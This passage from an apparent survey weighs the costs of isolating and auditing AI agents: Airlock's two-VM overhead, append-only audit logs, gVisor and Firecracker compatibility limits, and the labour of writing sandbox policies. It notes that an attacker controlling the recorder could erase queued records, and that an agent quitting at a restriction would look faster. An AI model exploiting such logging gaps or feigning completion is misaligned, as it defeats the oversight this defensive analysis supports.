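In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) measured the overhead that isolation adds to an agent's complete task. Airlock runs the agent in one virtual machine and the program that enforces its rules in another, and the processor's hardware protects both from the host. An agent that takes over its own kernel still can't change the rules or read the credentials. The baseline ran the same software in a single protected virtual machine, so the experiment measured the overhead of the second machine, not of virtualisation itself.

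The agent did 12 tasks six times in each arrangement. Time spent on the local machine rose from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds per task, or 33 percent. The whole task took only 7 percent longer, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7, because the model accounted for about 65 seconds in each case. The researchers used a small development board that only approximates the intended hardware, where they expect the overhead to be lower.

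Much of the delay the defences add is hard to notice because models are slow, but it could become annoying as models speed up. If the model had answered ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the tasks would have taken about 26 and 33 seconds, a difference of 24 percent.

### Records

Abdollahi and colleagues also tested an audit log that an attacker cannot rewrite, because it is sent to an outside service that only accepts additions. This increased the average task time by another 4 percent, from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds.

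Nearly all the delay came from waiting for an outside service to confirm a record of each new secure web connection before the agent could open it. Each confirmation took about a quarter of a second, and a task opened 14.6 such connections on average. Records of file use went into a queue instead, which took about a millionth of a second each. The busiest run made 236,000 file requests, and recording them added 0.16 seconds. Waiting for confirmation ensures that a connection is on record before any data leaves. With a queue, an attacker who takes over the recorder might destroy the last few records before they are sent.

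Ten million records a day would take ten seconds of processor time at a millionth of a second each. Storing and searching them is probably the bigger burden. Assuming 200 bytes per record, one machine would produce 2 GB a day, and 300 machines would produce 54 TB in 90 days. A recorder can save space by merging repeated events, for example when a parser reads one file in a thousand pieces. The provenance graph still shows that the parser read the file, but detectors that rely on the order or timing of system calls lose that information. Analysts also spend time on false alarms.

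### Work and lost features

A sandbox can also make a program fail. In 2019 gVisor supported 211 of 319 Linux system calls, so a program that needed any of the other 108 might not run. *Sandlock* reports that build tools can still have trouble with gVisor because they rely on fine details of how Linux behaves. AWS notes that Firecracker leaves out graphics and accelerator chips, which keeps it small and fast but makes it unsuitable for some jobs. DeepSeek runs four kinds of sandbox for this reason, including full virtual machines for Android and for programs with graphics.

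Someone also has to keep the restrictions working. *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (2021) reports that Ant Group, a payments company, had to find and remove bottlenecks before it could use gVisor widely. When gVisor's developers made their system-call filter faster, they also wrote a program to generate test cases and confirm that the new version gave the same answers as the old one. A company with one internal application is unlikely to test its filter this way. If an updated library makes a system call that the old version didn't, the filter may block it and break the application, and the quickest fix is to turn the filter off.

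Writing a separate policy for every task soon becomes impractical. In one week, DeepSeek's containers used 102,171 different workspaces, each with its own code and supporting software. At ten minutes each, writing their policies would take about 17,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's work. Templates reduce the work, but each must permit whatever the tasks it covers need. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a sandbox request allows access to the public Python package site and denies access to the JavaScript one. These rules take seconds to write and work for thousands of tasks, but they permit access to everything on the Python site.

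Default settings have to suit many different programs, which helps explain why so many programs have permissions they don't use. Docker, for example, grants containers the Linux capability to send raw network packets by default, but only one container image in the BEACON study needed it. Docker's developers can't know which image that will be, and removing the permission would break it. The study tested published software, so it doesn't show how often companies tighten the defaults before using that software. In one case, at Hugging Face, nobody had tightened them for a worker whose token gave access to a cluster-management secret.

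People also remove restrictions that get in their way. Skarlatos and colleagues cite Oracle's finding that large filters were slowing its customers' applications, and they argue that such slowdowns force users to give up either speed or security. Users of AI agents make a similar choice when they switch off approval prompts.

### What to spend on

A separate account, the no-new-privileges flag and fewer Linux capabilities should add almost no overhead while a program runs. The kernel checks permissions whichever account the program uses, and refusing a request takes no longer than granting it. This is an inference from the design, not a benchmark result. A filter based on system call numbers also adds very little overhead on a recent kernel, except for very short programs. For all of these defences, the main effort is finding out what the program needs.

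gVisor is cheap for calculation and for agents that wait on a model, and expensive for small web requests and programs that open many files. MicroVMs cost memory, which matters most to a company running thousands of them. The expense is also easier to justify when the sandbox has something outside it to protect. gVisor's guide points out that sandboxing a trusted database may achieve little, because the data an attacker wants is already inside.

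The downsides of restricting an agent with broad tasks are much less certain, because lost speed is only one of them. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. On tasks that mainly used the disk, the agent finished 4 percent sooner under Airlock because it happened to take fewer steps. An agent that gave up when it met a restriction would look faster still. The PORTICO experiments counted unfinished tasks but not the time spent writing contracts. To compare two ways of restricting an agent, a company would need one trial that measured the time, the model fees, the share of tasks done correctly and the hours spent writing policies.
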